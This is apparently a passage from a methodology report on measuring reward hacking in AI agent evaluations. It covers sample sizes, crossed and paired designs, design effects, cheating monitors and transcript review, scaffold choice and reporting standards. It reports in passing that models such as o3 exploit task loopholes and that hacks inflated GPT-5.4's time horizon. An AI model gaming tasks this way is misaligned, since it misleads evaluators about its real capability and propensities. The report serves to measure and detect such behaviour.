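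To estimate the effect of testing time, an evaluator can randomly select as many runs and transcript reviews from a long evaluation as a few days would allow, then recalculate the reward hacking rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate from a short evaluation would vary and whether its average differs from the full evaluation's rate.

Suppose a long evaluation has 1,000 runs, and full review finds 40 hacks, a rate of 4%. The monitor flagged 30 of those hacks and 50 honest runs. A quarter of the runs, or 250, would contain about 20 flags, and reviewers with time to read half of those flags would confirm about four hacks. The evaluator would report a rate of about 1.5% if it counted only confirmed hacks, or about 5.5% if it also counted the unread flags.

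Random selection only approximates a shorter evaluation, because a hurried evaluator would probably review the highest-scoring runs first and drop the slowest tasks. If the logs record when each run and review took place, the evaluator can instead use only those completed by day 3 or day 15.

To measure the effect of better prompts or repaired tasks, the evaluator would have to run the model again with the first day's prompts and the unrepaired tasks, because logs alone can't show it. The evaluator would also need reviewers who had not seen the later findings, since somebody who already knows a hack will spot it faster.

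### How many runs would this take?

For two conditions with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation is:

runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 runs per condition, but distinguishing 20% from 40% takes only about 80.

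A crossed design needs fewer runs than separate experiments because each main effect compares one half of all the runs with the other half. If the average reward hacking rates in the two halves are 1% and 2%, about 4,600 runs in total, or 575 per combination, are enough to detect any of the three main effects. Three separate experiments would need about 13,800. Detecting an interaction, which is a difference between two effects, takes about four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size, so a one-point interaction needs roughly 18,400. If the average rates are 20% and 40%, a main effect needs only about 160 runs and a 20-point interaction about 640.

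An evaluator could run four well-chosen combinations instead of all eight, but this works only if the interactions are small. In the invented table, the combinations early–bare–hidden, early–native–visible, released–bare–visible and released–native–hidden give the correct main effects for the checkpoint and the scoring code. But the estimated effect of the scaffold is 7 points instead of 2, because it includes the interaction between the other two conditions. Ludwig and colleagues found a large interaction between prompt and network access, so assuming small interactions here would be risky.

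METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, typically with eight attempts at each task. That gives about 1,840 runs per model, slightly too few to distinguish a 1% reward hacking rate from a 2% rate even if all the runs were independent. Running the whole suite in all eight combinations would take about 14,700 runs. If a monitor flagged 7% of them, as METR's did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, people would need to check about 1,000 transcripts. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than two working weeks, and difficult cases take longer.

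#### Comparing the same tasks

Some tasks lead to far more cheating than others, as o3's HCAST results showed, so two random selections of tasks could produce different rates even if the model behaved identically. Running both conditions on the same tasks and subtracting the rates task by task removes this source of noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of such a paired difference over *n* tasks, where *A* and *B* are the results on a task under the two conditions:

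[Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)] ÷ *n*

The covariance is positive if the tasks with more cheating under one condition also have more under the other. If *A* and *B* vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, so the evaluator needs half as many tasks. The reduction is smaller when hacks are rare and each task runs only once, because each result then depends mostly on chance.

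#### Why eight runs of one task are not eight independent results

If a task has an obvious loophole, a model may exploit it in all eight runs. Those runs tell the evaluator a lot about that task but little about how common such loopholes are. The *design effect* measures how much this repetition inflates the variance:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models that edit code, had 36 tasks and 13 repeats. Its design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. With 13 comparisons on every task, its 468 comparisons would give about as much information as 195 independent ones at the lowest design effect and 38 at the highest.

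Tasks within a family in METR's suite are also similar, so even the 230 tasks are not fully independent. Adding new task families therefore usually helps more than adding runs per task. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly, Miller shows that running each task four times instead of once halves the variance, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

All of this matters when the evaluator wants to generalise to other tasks. If the evaluator claims only that one checkpoint cheats more than another on these 230 tasks, repeated runs are much more useful, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty.

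### METR's partly crossed experiment

METR came close to a crossed design in January 2026, when it changed its task suite and moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK institute's Inspect. It ran three models on both suites in both systems, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The estimates are time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
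|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the estimate rises by 25 minutes from the first column to the last, but those two columns alone can't show whether the new suite or the change of software caused the rise. The middle columns suggest it was the new suite, which raised the estimate by 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old suite and raised it by 3 on the new one. The effect of the software may depend on the suite, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the 95% interval for o3 on the old suite in Inspect runs from 39 to 150 minutes.

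METR also used a paired test to compare five models' scores on the old tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR took as evidence that both were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The other three models' scores did not differ significantly. The effect of the new suite is harder to interpret because METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 at the same time.

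These results are about capability, but if METR still has the transcripts, it could run a cheating monitor over them and fill in the same table with reward hacking rates, without doing any new runs.

### A shared scaffold or a native one?

Running models in the same scaffold helps to compare the models themselves. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, argues that a score from a product such as Codex or Claude Code partly reflects the product's engineering, and that nobody can reproduce the score after the product changes. The benchmark uses its own scaffold, which runs identical code for every model.

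Identical code may still suit some models better than others. In preliminary results from METR, Claude Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. *Claw-Eval* checked for one such bias by counting how often its tool format rejected each model's commands, and found no sign that the format favoured Claude. Evaluators of reward hacking could make the same check, since a model that keeps getting error messages may be more likely to look for a shortcut.

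Results from a native scaffold can support a claim about the product people use, but the evaluator should name the product version because the results may not apply to the next one.

| Claim | Scaffold to use |
|---|---|
| Model A cheats more than model B in the same setup | Shared |
| Users of this product will see about this much cheating | Native, in the version they use |
| The released model cheats less than the checkpoint | Either, but the same for both; ideally each in turn |
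| The scaffold changes how often this model cheats | Both, with the same checkpoint |

OpenAI made a similar distinction in its May 2026 guidance. It recommended standard scaffolds for controlled comparisons and the strongest credible setup for claims about the most a model can do. It also suggested that Codex, which is open source, could serve as the shared scaffold for coding tests. That would keep the software constant, but only OpenAI's models would be running in their native scaffold.

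### What evaluators should report

OpenAI also lists what a report should contain, including the claim the evaluator is testing, the model and its reasoning setting, the scaffold, the tools, the safeguards, and the budget in tokens, attempts, time and cost. The report should also explain how the evaluator looked for reward hacking and how confirmed cases affected the score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, for example, the estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after METR stopped counting hacks as successes. The list doesn't include how long the evaluator had for testing or how many transcripts people read, both of which would help a reader judge a reward hacking rate.

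Other standards ask for many of the same details:

- *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state the tools, scaffolding and resource limits.
- *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for agent evaluations. It includes the exact model, the scaffold, network access and repeated trials, and it separates attempts from verified successes.
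- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, provider, settings and code version, and to keep full logs. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.

The network's document recommends always keeping scoring the same but choosing prompts and settings to suit the evaluation's purpose. However, it excludes agent evaluations and propensity tests, and measuring a reward hacking rate usually involves both. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft that does cover agents, open for comment until the end of March 2026, though following it would be voluntary.

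Published descriptions can still leave out a condition that matters. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading the transcripts they had posted. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave its highest score for an agent benchmark to AgentBench, whose paper describes the prompts and turn limits. Even that paper doesn't identify the exact software environment or report the cost in tokens or dollars, so another team could follow it and still run a different test.
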